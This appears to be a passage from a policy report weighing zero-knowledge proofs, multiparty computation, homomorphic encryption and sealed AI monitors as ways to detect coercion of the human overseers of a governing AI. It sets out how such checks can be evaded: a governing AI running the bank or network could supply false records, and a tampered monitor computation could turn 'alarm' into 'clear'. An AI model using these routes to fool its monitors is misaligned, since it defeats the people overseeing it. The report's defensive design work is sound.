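Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The prover makes the proof, and the verifier checks it.

The witness is the private information that shows the public statement is true. For the statement "this customer is over 18", the witness might be a birth certificate. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness succeeds. Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have written a convincing record of the exchange alone, without the witness, so the record contains no information about the witness.

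Claus Schnorr published a protocol in 1989 that is simple enough to work through by hand. In this example, an overseer has a public key, 13, and wants to prove that they know the secret number used to calculate it, 7. The key is 2^7 modulo 23, which is the remainder when 128 is divided by 23.

1. The overseer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
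3. The overseer computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
4. The verifier checks that 2^3 equals 16 × 13^3 modulo 23. Both come to 8.

Someone who knows the secret can answer any challenge. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same opening number could calculate the secret from the two answers, so an impostor can prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges. Three rounds reduce the impostor's chance to 1 in 1,331. The verifier learns nothing about the secret 7, because the verifier could have chosen the challenge 3 and the answer 3 first, then calculated the opening number that fits, 16. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to find the secret by trial, and one round is enough.

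### A quarter's payments

On appointment, each overseer could declare their bank accounts in a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the account numbers without revealing them. Every quarter, the overseer would prove that no payment above €10,000 had reached those accounts. The public statement would contain the commitment, the dates, the limit and the bank's public key. The private input, called the witness, would be the account numbers and the bank's signed records. The proof would have to show that the signature was valid, that the accounts matched the commitment, that the records covered the whole quarter, and that every incoming payment was within the limit.

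Even the last comparison needs care, because proof systems also do their arithmetic modulo a prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving what an AI model computed, and warns that a prover can cheat if a relation holds modulo the prime but fails in ordinary arithmetic. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433. If the overseer received €12,000, subtracting it from the €10,000 limit gives −2,000, which becomes 2,130,704,433, a positive number that makes the payment appear to be under the limit. The proof must therefore also show that the payment and the difference are both small numbers.

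This check would mainly detect bribes, and a briber who knew the limit could evade it by paying €9,900 at a time. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that people who know a test in detail can satisfy it while defeating its purpose. A limit on each sender's quarterly total would be harder to evade.

An honest overseer who had just sold a flat couldn't produce the proof, and its absence would reveal that they had received a large payment. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) identifies a similar leak in proofs about AI models, where hidden data may determine whether a proof can be produced. The panel could exempt payments from approved senders, such as employers and property lawyers, and the overseer could prove that an exemption applied without revealing which one.

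### Records from a real bank

None of this works if overseers can invent their own bank records. The simplest remedy is for the bank to sign the records, but then the bank decides what its customers may prove. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to authenticate the records without the bank's help.

A saved copy of a bank's web page proves little, even if the connection was secure. The browser and the bank share the keys that authenticate their messages, so the customer could forge a message from the bank. DECO prevents this by splitting the customer's side of the connection.

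1. The overseer and the verifier jointly play the part of the browser, and each holds a share of the authentication key. The bank sees an ordinary connection.
2. They jointly compute the code that authenticates the overseer's request, without the verifier seeing the password.
3. The bank replies, and the overseer gives the verifier a copy of the encrypted reply. Only then does the verifier release its share of the key, when it is too late to forge a different reply.
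4. The overseer proves the agreed statement about the reply in zero knowledge.

The verifier also needs to know where in the reply a figure came from, since an overseer could pass off a little-used savings account as the current account. DECO lets the overseer prove that the figure appears in the expected place.

In DECO's tests, using data from a university website to prove that a student was over 18 took 3.7 seconds, and two more complicated proofs took about 13 seconds each. One of those covered a record of only 408 bytes, so a proof covering three months of transactions would take longer, but the result isn't urgent.

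TLSNotary, a similar project, also has the customer and verifier run the connection jointly. Its *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports running times of 14.9 seconds over cable and 4.0 seconds over fibre. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* describes a newer option that is faster but has weaker guarantees. The verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the customer and the bank's website, then checks a proof about it. The customer holds the complete keys, so a customer who could also tamper with the network between the verifier and the bank could insert a false reply. If the governing AI runs the network, the panel should use the slower joint mode.

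Zhang and colleagues assume that the server is honest. If the governing AI ran the bank's computers, it could supply a false bank statement, and the overseer's proof about it would still be valid. A signature from the bank would have the same weakness.

### What the records leave out

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a fixed set of data passes a test a computer can run, but "I am not being coerced" is not a claim that can be tested this way. Two overseers could have identical records even though kidnappers are holding the daughter of one of them. The coerced overseer could prove anything from those records that the other could, because zero-knowledge proofs are complete, meaning that anyone whose data passes the test can produce a valid proof. The kidnappers would probably insist that the overseer produce it, because a missing proof would attract attention.

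A proof about declared accounts also doesn't cover undeclared ones, so it would miss a bribe paid to a cousin or into a cryptocurrency wallet the panel doesn't know about. A bank could prove that an overseer's name is not on its customer list, but that would cover only one bank. Secure multiparty computation is the tool for searching several institutions' data together.

The panel should therefore treat a successful proof as very weak evidence that an overseer is not being coerced. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of uncoerced overseers and 98% of coerced ones could pass in a given week. A pass would multiply the odds of coercion by 0.98/0.99, barely changing them. A failure would double the odds, from 1 in 7,799 to about 1 in 3,900. The real gap between the two pass rates would probably also be small, because someone can be coerced without being paid.

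### Receipts for the coercer

A blackmailer might order an overseer not to hire a guard or write to the police, then demand proof from the overseer's bank and email accounts. The blackmailer could act as the verifier in DECO, which works with ordinary websites without needing their cooperation. This would be most useful to a distant coercer who couldn't watch the overseer open the accounts. Some voting systems use fake credentials to keep coercers from getting this kind of evidence about votes.

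Some proofs convince only the person who took part in them. If the overseer showed a blackmailer the record of the Schnorr exchange, the numbers 16, 3 and 3 would not convince the blackmailer, because the verifier could have made them up. But many practical systems remove the verifier from the exchange. The prover generates the challenge by putting the first message through a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably. Anyone can check such a proof later, so it can be used as a receipt.

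DECO's proofs convince other people only if they trust the verifier. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a version in which a notary signs a commitment to the web session, and the user can later show chosen parts of the session to others. This would be useful to an overseer who had to satisfy fourteen colleagues, but also to a blackmailer.

In 1996, Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo proposed a partial remedy called a designated-verifier proof. The overseer proves that *either* the statement about payments is true *or* they know the verifier's secret key. The verifier knows that the overseer doesn't have the key, so the statement must be true. A blackmailer who sees the same proof can't be sure, because the verifier could have used the key to fabricate it.

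This protects the overseer only if the blackmailer believes that the verifier might fabricate proofs. The panel could encourage that belief by having the verifier give overseers fakes on request. But if the key were in an enclave running a program that never made fakes, the blackmailer would know from attestation that every proof was genuine. The blackmailer could also avoid the problem by demanding either a proof designated for them or the overseer's banking password.

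### Proofs about the monitoring system

Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to checking the monitoring system than the overseers' lives, because the system's rules and inputs can be fixed in advance. An overseer could prove that they held one of the fifteen seats, and so were eligible to submit a complaint, without revealing which seat. The wording of the complaint might still reveal who wrote it.

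The operator could also prove that a published count of alarms was correct. Each week the monitor would record a 1 for each overseer who triggered an alarm and a 0 for each who didn't, putting each number in a separate commitment. This would make 195 commitments in a thirteen-week quarter. With a common type of commitment, multiplying the commitments produces a commitment to the sum of their values, so the operator can reveal the total without revealing the individual results. The operator must also prove that every commitment contains a 0 or a 1, because a hidden −1 could cancel out an alarm. A correct count may still consist entirely of false alarms, and whether to publish it is a separate decision.

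The most valuable proof would show that the approved monitor examined the committed messages and produced the reported result. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement for AI, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Forging a hardware report, as in the TEE.fail attack, wouldn't help anyone fake such a proof.

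Whoever generates the proof needs the messages, though, so the proof doesn't hide them from the operator of the machine it's generated on. The panel could generate the proof inside an enclave. Someone who broke into the enclave could read the messages but still couldn't forge a result.

Proofs also make it easier to keep a detector's design secret while letting overseers check it. The prover can hide the program and still show that it matches a commitment that inspectors approved. Overseers would have to trust the inspectors' judgement of the program, but they could check for themselves that nobody had replaced it.

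### The cost of proving an AI's answer

The think tank IFP called cryptographic proofs for AI "egregiously expensive" in an essay arguing for special hardware instead. That was fair at the time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to prove one token (a word or part of a word) from Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model. Proofs have since come to need far less computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the older zkLLM system, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another, DeepProve. Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026, and Pogorelec (2026) reports its speed in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The models and hardware differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

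| System | Model | Proving cost | Limitation for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | Slow, even for a small model |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds on 32 processor threads | Very small model and very short text |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor | Checks only one output token by default |
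| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds on one graphics processor | Tolerates some incorrect computation |

FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the same model normally. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Checking only one output token would be a serious limitation for a chatbot, but a monitor could give its whole answer in one token, "alarm" or "clear".

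Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If an overseer's weekly messages came to 65,000 tokens, proving the monitor's work would cost about a dollar a week for each overseer, or roughly $800 a year for the whole panel. But Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation, which in this case would include private messages. FlashProve is zero-knowledge and could process the same week's messages in about ten minutes.

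FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Song objects that commercial providers don't run this version. A panel could use the whole-number version as its monitor, provided it tested that version's accuracy. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, Sable's version matched the original's next token only 86.3% of the time, although it lost less than two percentage points on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

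FlashProve-Next is designed to prove the original computation by checking random samples of it. At its default settings, a provider can skip almost half of the work undetected. The checks may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but they could miss a small change to a monitor's computation that turns "alarm" into "clear".

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify the protocol's security, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match. A panel would also have to adapt these systems, which are built for customers who already know what they asked the AI. In a coercion monitor, the question contains the overseer's messages, so it would have to move from the public statement into the private witness. The monitor would also need to read more than the 1,024 tokens at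 a time covered by FlashProve's published tests, because a threat can depend on a remark from three weeks earlier.

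## What could secure multiparty computation contribute?

Proving that a monitor gave the right answer still requires a machine that can see the overseer's records. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by letting a bank, a telephone company and a security office jointly work out whether their records together justify an alarm, while each keeps its own records to itself.

The standard definition of security compares the protocol with an imaginary referee whom nobody can bribe, threaten or hack. Everyone gives the referee their data in private, and the referee announces only the result. The protocol is secure if a dishonest participant can do no more harm in it than they could with the referee. A bank could still submit false data, because the referee would have accepted it too, but the institutions can check signatures on the data within the computation, although this requires more computation.

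### Splitting a number

Suppose the bank wants to share the number 7 among the three institutions, using arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. It picks two random digits, 2 and 6, as the first two shares. The third share is then 9, which makes the total end in 7 (2 + 6 + 9 = 17). Someone who sees only the 2 and the 6 learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have, because the missing share could be any digit, and so could the secret.

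The institutions can add two secrets without sending anything. If the shares of a second secret, 4, are 3, 8 and 3, each institution adds its new share to its share of the first secret, and the results are 5, 4 and 2. These total 11, which ends in 1, as does 7 + 4.

Multiplying is harder, because (2 + 6 + 9) × (3 + 8 + 3) expands into nine products, and somebody has to know both factors of each. One solution is to give each institution two of the three shares: the bank gets the first and second, the telephone company the second and third, and the security office the third and first. Between them they can now compute all nine products:

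- Bank: 2×3 + 2×8 + 6×3 = 40, which ends in 0.
- Telephone company: 6×8 + 6×3 + 9×8 = 138, which ends in 8.
- Security office: 9×3 + 9×3 + 2×3 = 60, which ends in 0.

The total is 8, the last digit of 7 × 4. Each institution then adds a random mask to its result and sends the masked result to a neighbour, so that everyone again holds two shares. The three masks are chosen to cancel out. Each multiplication therefore requires every institution to send one message.

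### Two warning signs out of three

The three institutions can use this method to check one overseer for one week. The bank looks for an unusual payment, the telephone company for repeated calls from an unknown number, and the security office for strangers watching the overseer's home. Each writes down 1 if it finds its sign and 0 if it doesn't. Call these findings *a*, *b* and *c*, and count every even total as 0 and every odd total as 1. Then:

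alarm = *a* + (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)

If *a* is 0, this reduces to *b* × *c*, so both of the other signs must be present. If *a* is 1, the product cancels that 1 only when *b* and *c* are both 0, so one other sign is enough. Computing the rule takes a single multiplication.

In the table, the bank and the security office have each found something and the telephone company hasn't.

| Value | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | Total |
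|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, from the bank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b*, from the telephone company | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *c*, from the security office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* + *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* + *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product of the last two rows | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product after adding masks 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Masked product + *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The institutions send the shares in the bottom row to whoever handles alarms, who adds them and gets 1. The institutions shouldn't add the shares themselves, because a bank that had found nothing would learn from an alarm that both of the others had found something.

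If each sign appears in 90% of coerced weeks and 1% of other weeks, independently of the others, this rule catches about 97% of coerced weeks and gives a false alarm in about one check in 3,400. If one of the panel's 7,800 checks covered a coerced week, about 30% of alarms would be correct. That share would be lower if the signs had innocent causes in common.

### Cheating and collusion

Passive cheaters follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from the messages they receive, while active cheaters also break the rules. In the example, an employee at the bank could change the bank's masked product from 0 to 1, which would change the final answer from 1 to 0 and suppress the alarm. A protocol designed only for passive cheating wouldn't detect this. Many actively secure protocols attach to every shared value a checksum computed with a key that no institution holds in full, so a changed share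 fails the check.

Protocols also differ in how many dishonest participants they can withstand. The example needs an honest majority, because any two of the institutions together hold all three shares and could read every finding. A dishonest-majority protocol protects an honest institution even if all the others collude, since they learn only the result and whatever they can infer from it and their own data. But such a protocol can't guarantee a result, because one institution can stop the computation. The panel would have to treat a missing result like a missing message from an enclave, as a reason to check on the overseer in person.

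With more institutions, designers can protect against both collusion and absences. Seven institutions could share the data so that at least three would have to collude to read it, and the computation could continue with any two absent.

Joseph and Ganapathy's *SoK* measured the overhead of the stronger guarantees. One test compared each of an image's 65,536 pixels with a brightness threshold, much like comparing payments with a limit.

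| Protocol | Protection | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties | One passive cheat | 0.08 seconds | 8.1 MB |
| Two parties | One passive cheat | 1.36 seconds | 203 MB |
| Two parties | One active cheat | 233 seconds | 40.8 GB |

Losing the honest majority made the test 17 times slower, and protecting against active cheating made it another 171 times slower. The panel could avoid most of that slowdown by using three institutions, since published three-party designs can detect active cheating with a few times the resources needed for passive security.

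### From sugar beet to bank robbers

The first large practical use was a Danish auction in January 2008, in which about 1,200 farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet. The farmers didn't want the only buyer, the sugar company Danisco, to see what prices they would accept. Danisco, the farmers' association and a research project each ran one of the three servers, and computing the market price took about half an hour. Danisco and the farmers had opposing interests, so they were unlikely to collude.

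In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council computed pay statistics for 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce, without any company showing its payroll to the others. The study found a larger gap between men's and women's pay than official estimates had. The analysis mostly required totals, and adding secret shares takes little computation.

Estonia's project was closer to a coercion monitor because it linked different institutions' records about the same people. In 2015 researchers joined about ten million tax records to half a million education records to find out whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time. They wanted statistics about a population, but a coercion alarm has to single out one person.

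Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum designed a protocol that does single people out, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014). Their example was an FBI case like Garfinkel's bank-robbery example, with about 150,000 telephone numbers recorded near the crime scenes and two robbers to find. The protocol has four steps:

1. The telephone companies encrypt their lists so that no single agency can read them.
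2. Several independent agencies, which could include a court, each add a layer of encryption with their own key and shuffle the lists. The order of the layers doesn't matter, so the same number looks the same at the end whichever list it came from.
3. The agencies compare the encrypted lists and count the matches.
4. If there are no more matches than the warrant allows, all the agencies cooperate to decrypt those entries and nothing else.

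Raising a number to a secret power works for step 2 because the order of the keys doesn't affect the result. For example, with keys 3 and 7, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23 each time, 5 becomes 10 and then 14. With the keys reversed, it becomes 17 and then 14. In tests published in 2016, the researchers searched 150,000 encrypted entries within ten minutes.

The panel could use such a search to find a stranger who had called several overseers before a vote, which a monitor examining one overseer at a time would miss. If each overseer had 200 contacts a week, there would be only 3,000 entries to compare. The search would also find journalists and lobbyists, and a careful coercer would evade it by using a different phone for each victim.

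### Detectors simple enough to run

An enclave is usually faster than multiparty computation. In Joseph and Ganapathy's tests, matching a vehicle between two cameras took 0.006 seconds with three-party computation and 0.001 or 0.002 seconds in an enclave, depending on the type of enclave. That difference wouldn't matter for a weekly check. But combining two video streams and recognizing objects with a neural network took 348 seconds with multiparty computation and 4.1 seconds in an enclave. Multiparty computation also sent 5.08 gigabytes of data, compared with 37 megabytes for the enclave. The multiparty protocol used in these comparisons protects only against passive cheating.

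Secure multiparty computation can handle small neural networks. Unruh, Ramirez Agudelo and Karl (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection*, used it to train a three-layer network to recognize cyberattacks in shared data. The network was about 94% accurate, close to the same network trained on unprotected data, but they warn that high overhead limits practical use. Training accounts for most of the overhead, and the panel could train its detector outside the secure computation, on volunteers' data.

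Large language models are much harder. In 2023, the PUMA system needed about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Progress since then has been rapid. zkSecurity's newsletter describes MOSAIC, which sends the work of running models with about 70 billion parameters to an outside computer while disguising the data, with little loss of accuracy.

| Detector | Main work | Practical for weekly checks? |
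|---|---|---|
| Two signs out of three | One multiplication | Yes, almost instantly |
| Payments or calls above a limit | Additions and comparisons | Yes, in seconds |
| One stranger contacting several overseers | Matching lists | Yes, in minutes at most |
| Small neural network that scores records | Thousands to millions of multiplications | Probably |
| Language model that reads messages | Billions of multiplications per token | Not yet with ordinary secret sharing |

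None of the practical detectors could read the threat itself, which would take a language model.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate with numbers it can't read, so the institutions wouldn't have to exchange messages at every multiplication. The leading schemes use a small random error to hide each number.

A toy version uses a secret key, 37, and keeps only the last two digits of every result. To encrypt a 1, the bank picks a random number, 21, and multiplies it by the key to get 777, which it shortens to 77. It adds a small error, 2, and then 50 to represent the 1. This gives 129, which it shortens to 29. The encrypted message is the pair (21, 29). The telephone company encrypts a 0 in the same way as (54, 97), using an error of −1 and adding nothing for the 0.

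A server without the key can add the pairs to get (75, 26). Someone with the key computes 75 × 37 = 2,775, keeps the last two digits, 75, and subtracts them from 26, which leaves −49, or 51 in this arithmetic. That is close to 50, so the answer is 1, the sum of the two findings. Multiplication is more complicated and makes the error grow much faster. If the error reaches 25, decryption can fail, so long calculations need a slow step that reduces it.

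Anyone who holds the whole key can decrypt every input as well as the answer. The institutions would therefore have to divide the key among themselves, and collusion would again be a risk.

Simple uses of secure computation add little computing time. A white paper in CAOE's *Workshop on Privacy Enhancing Technologies for the Homeland Security Enterprise* describes institutions that train an AI model together without pooling their records. Each trains a copy and encrypts it with CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme, and a central computer combines the copies without decrypting them. Encryption added about 15% to the computing time. Running a model on encrypted data takes far more computation than combining models does, so this figure is a poor guide to how much computing time an encrypted monitor would need. The institutions decrypt the combined model and may be able to tell from it whether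 a particular record was in the training data.

### Records that someone stores today

An overseer's medical history or affair could be useful to a blackmailer for decades. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the US National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. With homomorphic encryption, the institutions send their encrypted records to a server, so its operator doesn't need to intercept anything.

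Those records stay secret only while a mathematical problem called learning with errors, or LWE, stays hard. The problem is to recover the key from many pairs like (21, 29). This is easy when the key is one number, but real keys contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. LWE is equivalent to searching for nearby points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. To save time and space, the leading homomorphic schemes use polynomials, which give the lattice a repeating pattern. This structured version is called Ring-LWE.

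In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that exploits such patterns. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

Here *n* is the degree (the length of the polynomials), *k* is the rank (roughly the number of polynomial components), and poly(*k*) is some fixed power of *k*. For a fixed rank, the running time grows far more slowly with *n* than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, at least in theory.

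The algorithm is nowhere near practical. CIRG reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and digital signatures. NIST (2026), which issues the standards, says it remains confident in them and wants organisations to adopt them faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now.

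Those assurances don't cover homomorphic encryption, which uses lattices of a different shape. ML-KEM keeps the degree at 256 and gains strength by raising the rank, whereas CKKS and similar schemes keep the rank at its minimum and typically use degrees between 8,192 and 65,536. CIRG notes that the speedup grows with the degree, and Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's later comment that the attack's cost is also exponential in a power of the rank. High degree and low rank therefore favour the attack.

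The result also makes the usual way of strengthening these schemes, raising the degree *n*, less effective. Doubling *n* from 32,768 to 65,536, with other settings fixed, was expected to roughly double the exponent in the work an attack requires. In the new formula the exponent depends on (log *n*)², which rises only about 14%, from 15² to 16². This doesn't mean that anyone can break CKKS. Ryan stresses that the modulus and the size of the errors also matter a great deal, and CIRG's estimate of the work required doesn't extend to homomorphic schemes.

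Structured lattices had already suffered setbacks. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), a quantum computer could efficiently break Craig Gentry's 2009 scheme, the first fully homomorphic one, if the scheme used the lattice structure that is now standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme based on structured lattices. The HAWK attack is less relevant here because forging a signature doesn't reveal stored records.

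Ordinary computers may also pose a threat. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) prompted ChatGPT to derive an attack on Ring-LWE for keys made only of zeros and ones. The attack builds on the AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In the draft, Smart claims no practical attack and calls the numbers involved astronomical. But TFHE, another leading homomorphic scheme, commonly uses such keys, although its errors follow a different distribution from those in the main derivation.

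A panel that wanted homomorphic encryption could use unstructured lattices, though this would be considerably slower. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on these lattices and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them. But secret sharing has a clear advantage for information that must stay secret for decades, because an incomplete set of shares contains no information for a future computer to extract.

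That advantage disappears if an eavesdropper can collect a complete set of shares. The institutions would normally send shares over encrypted connections, and someone could record the traffic now and decrypt it later. In December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum's searches have a similar weakness, because a large quantum computer could undo encryption based on secret powers.

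A small panel could protect its shares with one-time pads, lists of random digits as long as the messages they disguise. No amount of computing power can break a pad that is kept secret and used only once. At a generous 100 bits per check, ten years of checks (7,800) would use less than 100 kilobytes of pad on each connection, which a courier could deliver on a memory stick. A detector that sent as much data as the three-party image test would need only about 63 gigabytes. The institutions would also need truly random masks, because fast implementations generate theirs from a short key, which a future attacker might recover.

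Pads can't stop the institutions from colluding later. If two of the three kept their shares, they could combine them twenty years on, perhaps after a merger or change of government. The institutions should therefore delete their shares after every check, but none can prove to the others that it hasn't kept a copy.

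## Could an AI monitor read everything and report almost nothing?

Recognizing a threat requires a language model, so the most ambitious proposal for the panel would put an AI in a sealed environment. The AI could read detailed data and follow any clue, but only a fixed kind of finding could leave the environment.

In *Security without Dystopia*, the technologist Eric Drexler presents this sealed search as one of several controls that designers can combine. The last column of the table gives an example of a rule for the panel.

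| Control | What it does | Possible rule for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Hides identities until someone has permission to learn them | An alarm carries a code that only the person who responds can match to a name |
| Query budget | Limits how many questions anyone can ask | One standard question per overseer per week |
| Query filter | Rejects questions outside an agreed subject | Questions about threats, never about voting intentions |
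| Time window | Opens records only for a set period | The last eight weeks and nothing older |
| Sealed search | Lets an AI use all the data but report only through a filter | One of a few fixed answers |
| Revocable permission with several keys | Makes deeper access depend on several people, who can withdraw it | No single person can approve a further question |

Time windows can also delay access. The panel could seal the monitor's logs during a vote and open them to auditors a year later.

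Drexler's precedents include arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites but limited how often inspectors came and what they could examine. Each government could have withdrawn from that agreement, but an overseer who dislikes the monitor can probably only resign.

A sealed AI could also check on institutions. Two organisations that distrust each other could hire an AI auditor to read one side's files, answer questions agreed in advance and then delete the files. The auditor could report whether it had seen enough of the records and whether anyone had tried to distort its conclusions. An auditor inside a public body could compare its internal records with its public claims. At the UK Post Office, it might have noticed that the company was defending its accounting software in public while staff recorded faults in it.

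Current models can do this work reasonably well, but people who act on a verdict without seeing the evidence need the verdict to be extremely reliable, and even more reliable if someone is manipulating the records. An ordinary regulator can have a person check the most serious findings, but a person checking a finding about the panel would have to read the message that the sealed environment exists to hide.

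### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party that cryptographers imagine. The parties agree on the model, the exact prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the property. A model examines each day's camera recordings and can answer only YES or NO when asked about severe damage. Both landlord and tenant are notified if the answer is YES, and no person has to watch the recordings.

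The scheme requires that the model keep no memory of what it reads, that users be able to verify where information can flow, and that the model be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues consider all three requirements only partly achievable today. They also accept that the scheme's guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, because a question in ordinary language has no exact definition on which to base a proof.

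In a test on 1,000 random networks, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, was right only 35% of the time about whether a colouring gave neighbouring points different colours. It accepted just 14% of the valid colourings, though 83% of those it accepted were valid. This question has an exact answer that a short computer program would always get right, so the panel should leave exact checks, such as payment limits, to ordinary code.

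The ban on memory could keep a coercion monitor from recognizing a threat that builds up over weeks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem with users at risk of harming themselves or others, whose separate conversations can each look harmless. OpenAI's solution is to keep short safety summaries for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That may be accurate enough to make a chatbot more careful, but an error in a summary about an overseer could cause false alarms for weeks. Even an accurate summary might record the secret that a blackmailer is using against the overseer.

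*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 blog post with a working prototype, suggests storing the original records encrypted with a key that only the enclave holds. The monitor could then reread the last eight weeks at every check and erase everything it had worked out. Each message would pass through the model eight times, which is affordable for fifteen people. But anyone who broke into the enclave would find eight weeks of records instead of one.

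### How much should it read?

The panel could give the monitor access to official channels only, to official channels and finances, or to nearly everything an overseer does.

| Scope | What the monitor reads | Coercion it could catch | What else it would see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official channels | Work email, work phone, calendar, meeting records | Threats sent to a work address; written pressure from colleagues or the governing AI | Staff disputes, medical appointments, private errands done at work | Threats to a private phone or a relative |
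| Official channels and finances | Also bank accounts, cards, loans and property | Payments to a blackmailer; a bribe that a blackmailer could later use | Debts, donations, therapy bills, a divorce lawyer, gifts to a lover | Threats that demand only a vote |
| Whole life | Also private messages, location, health records and home devices | Most written threats; hints spread over months; a relative who suddenly stops replying | Nearly everything, including the secret itself and the private lives of family and friends | Threats made in person, away from any device |

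Monitoring official channels would expose more of overseers' private lives than it might seem, since few people keep personal matters entirely out of their work accounts. It would be most useful for detecting coercion by a governing AI, which might have no other way to reach an overseer, and by colleagues who put threats in writing. Strangers also send threats to public addresses, but overseers can usually report those without embarrassment.

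Giving the monitor bank records as well would have limited benefit. They mainly reveal bribery, and the panel could check them with a zero-knowledge proof or a joint computation instead of showing them to a language model.

Data on overseers' whole lives would catch the most coercion, but it would also hold the most material that someone could use to coerce them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that ransomware gangs already threaten to leak stolen files, and that an attacker able to read all of a victim's emails and texts, look through their pictures and listen to nearby conversations could probably find something far more valuable. A whole-life monitor would gather the same material on fifteen powerful people in one place.

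Wider access can also make individual alarms less trustworthy, because a monitor that reads more will find more innocent oddities. Suppose a monitor that reads only official channels detects 20% of coerced weeks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while one that reads whole-life data detects 60% with a rate of 1%. If one of the panel's 7,800 checks covers a coerced week, about 2.5% of the narrow monitor's alarms would be right, compared with less than 0.8% of the wide monitor's.

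*Auditor in a box* distinguishes questions that need a cleverer model from questions that need information the model doesn't have. Whether someone whispered a threat in a car park is a question of the second kind, whichever scope the panel chooses.

Official channels look like the best starting point, but overseers could also forward any private message that worried them to the enclave. Someone who received an ambiguous text could then have it assessed without showing it to a person or going as far as sending a duress signal. This wouldn't help a victim determined to hide the threat, but it would let overseers choose which private data to share.

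### Can language models recognise a threat?

Researchers have mostly tested related tasks, such as moderating online posts or identifying abusive relationships. The results depend heavily on the definition the model receives. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes a test in which a model labelled lines of speech, mostly from films and web videos. The model labelled 715 lines as threats when the definition included giving orders, but only 129 when it was limited to threats of violence. The narrower definition suited that task, but it would exclude blackmail if used to monitor the panel.

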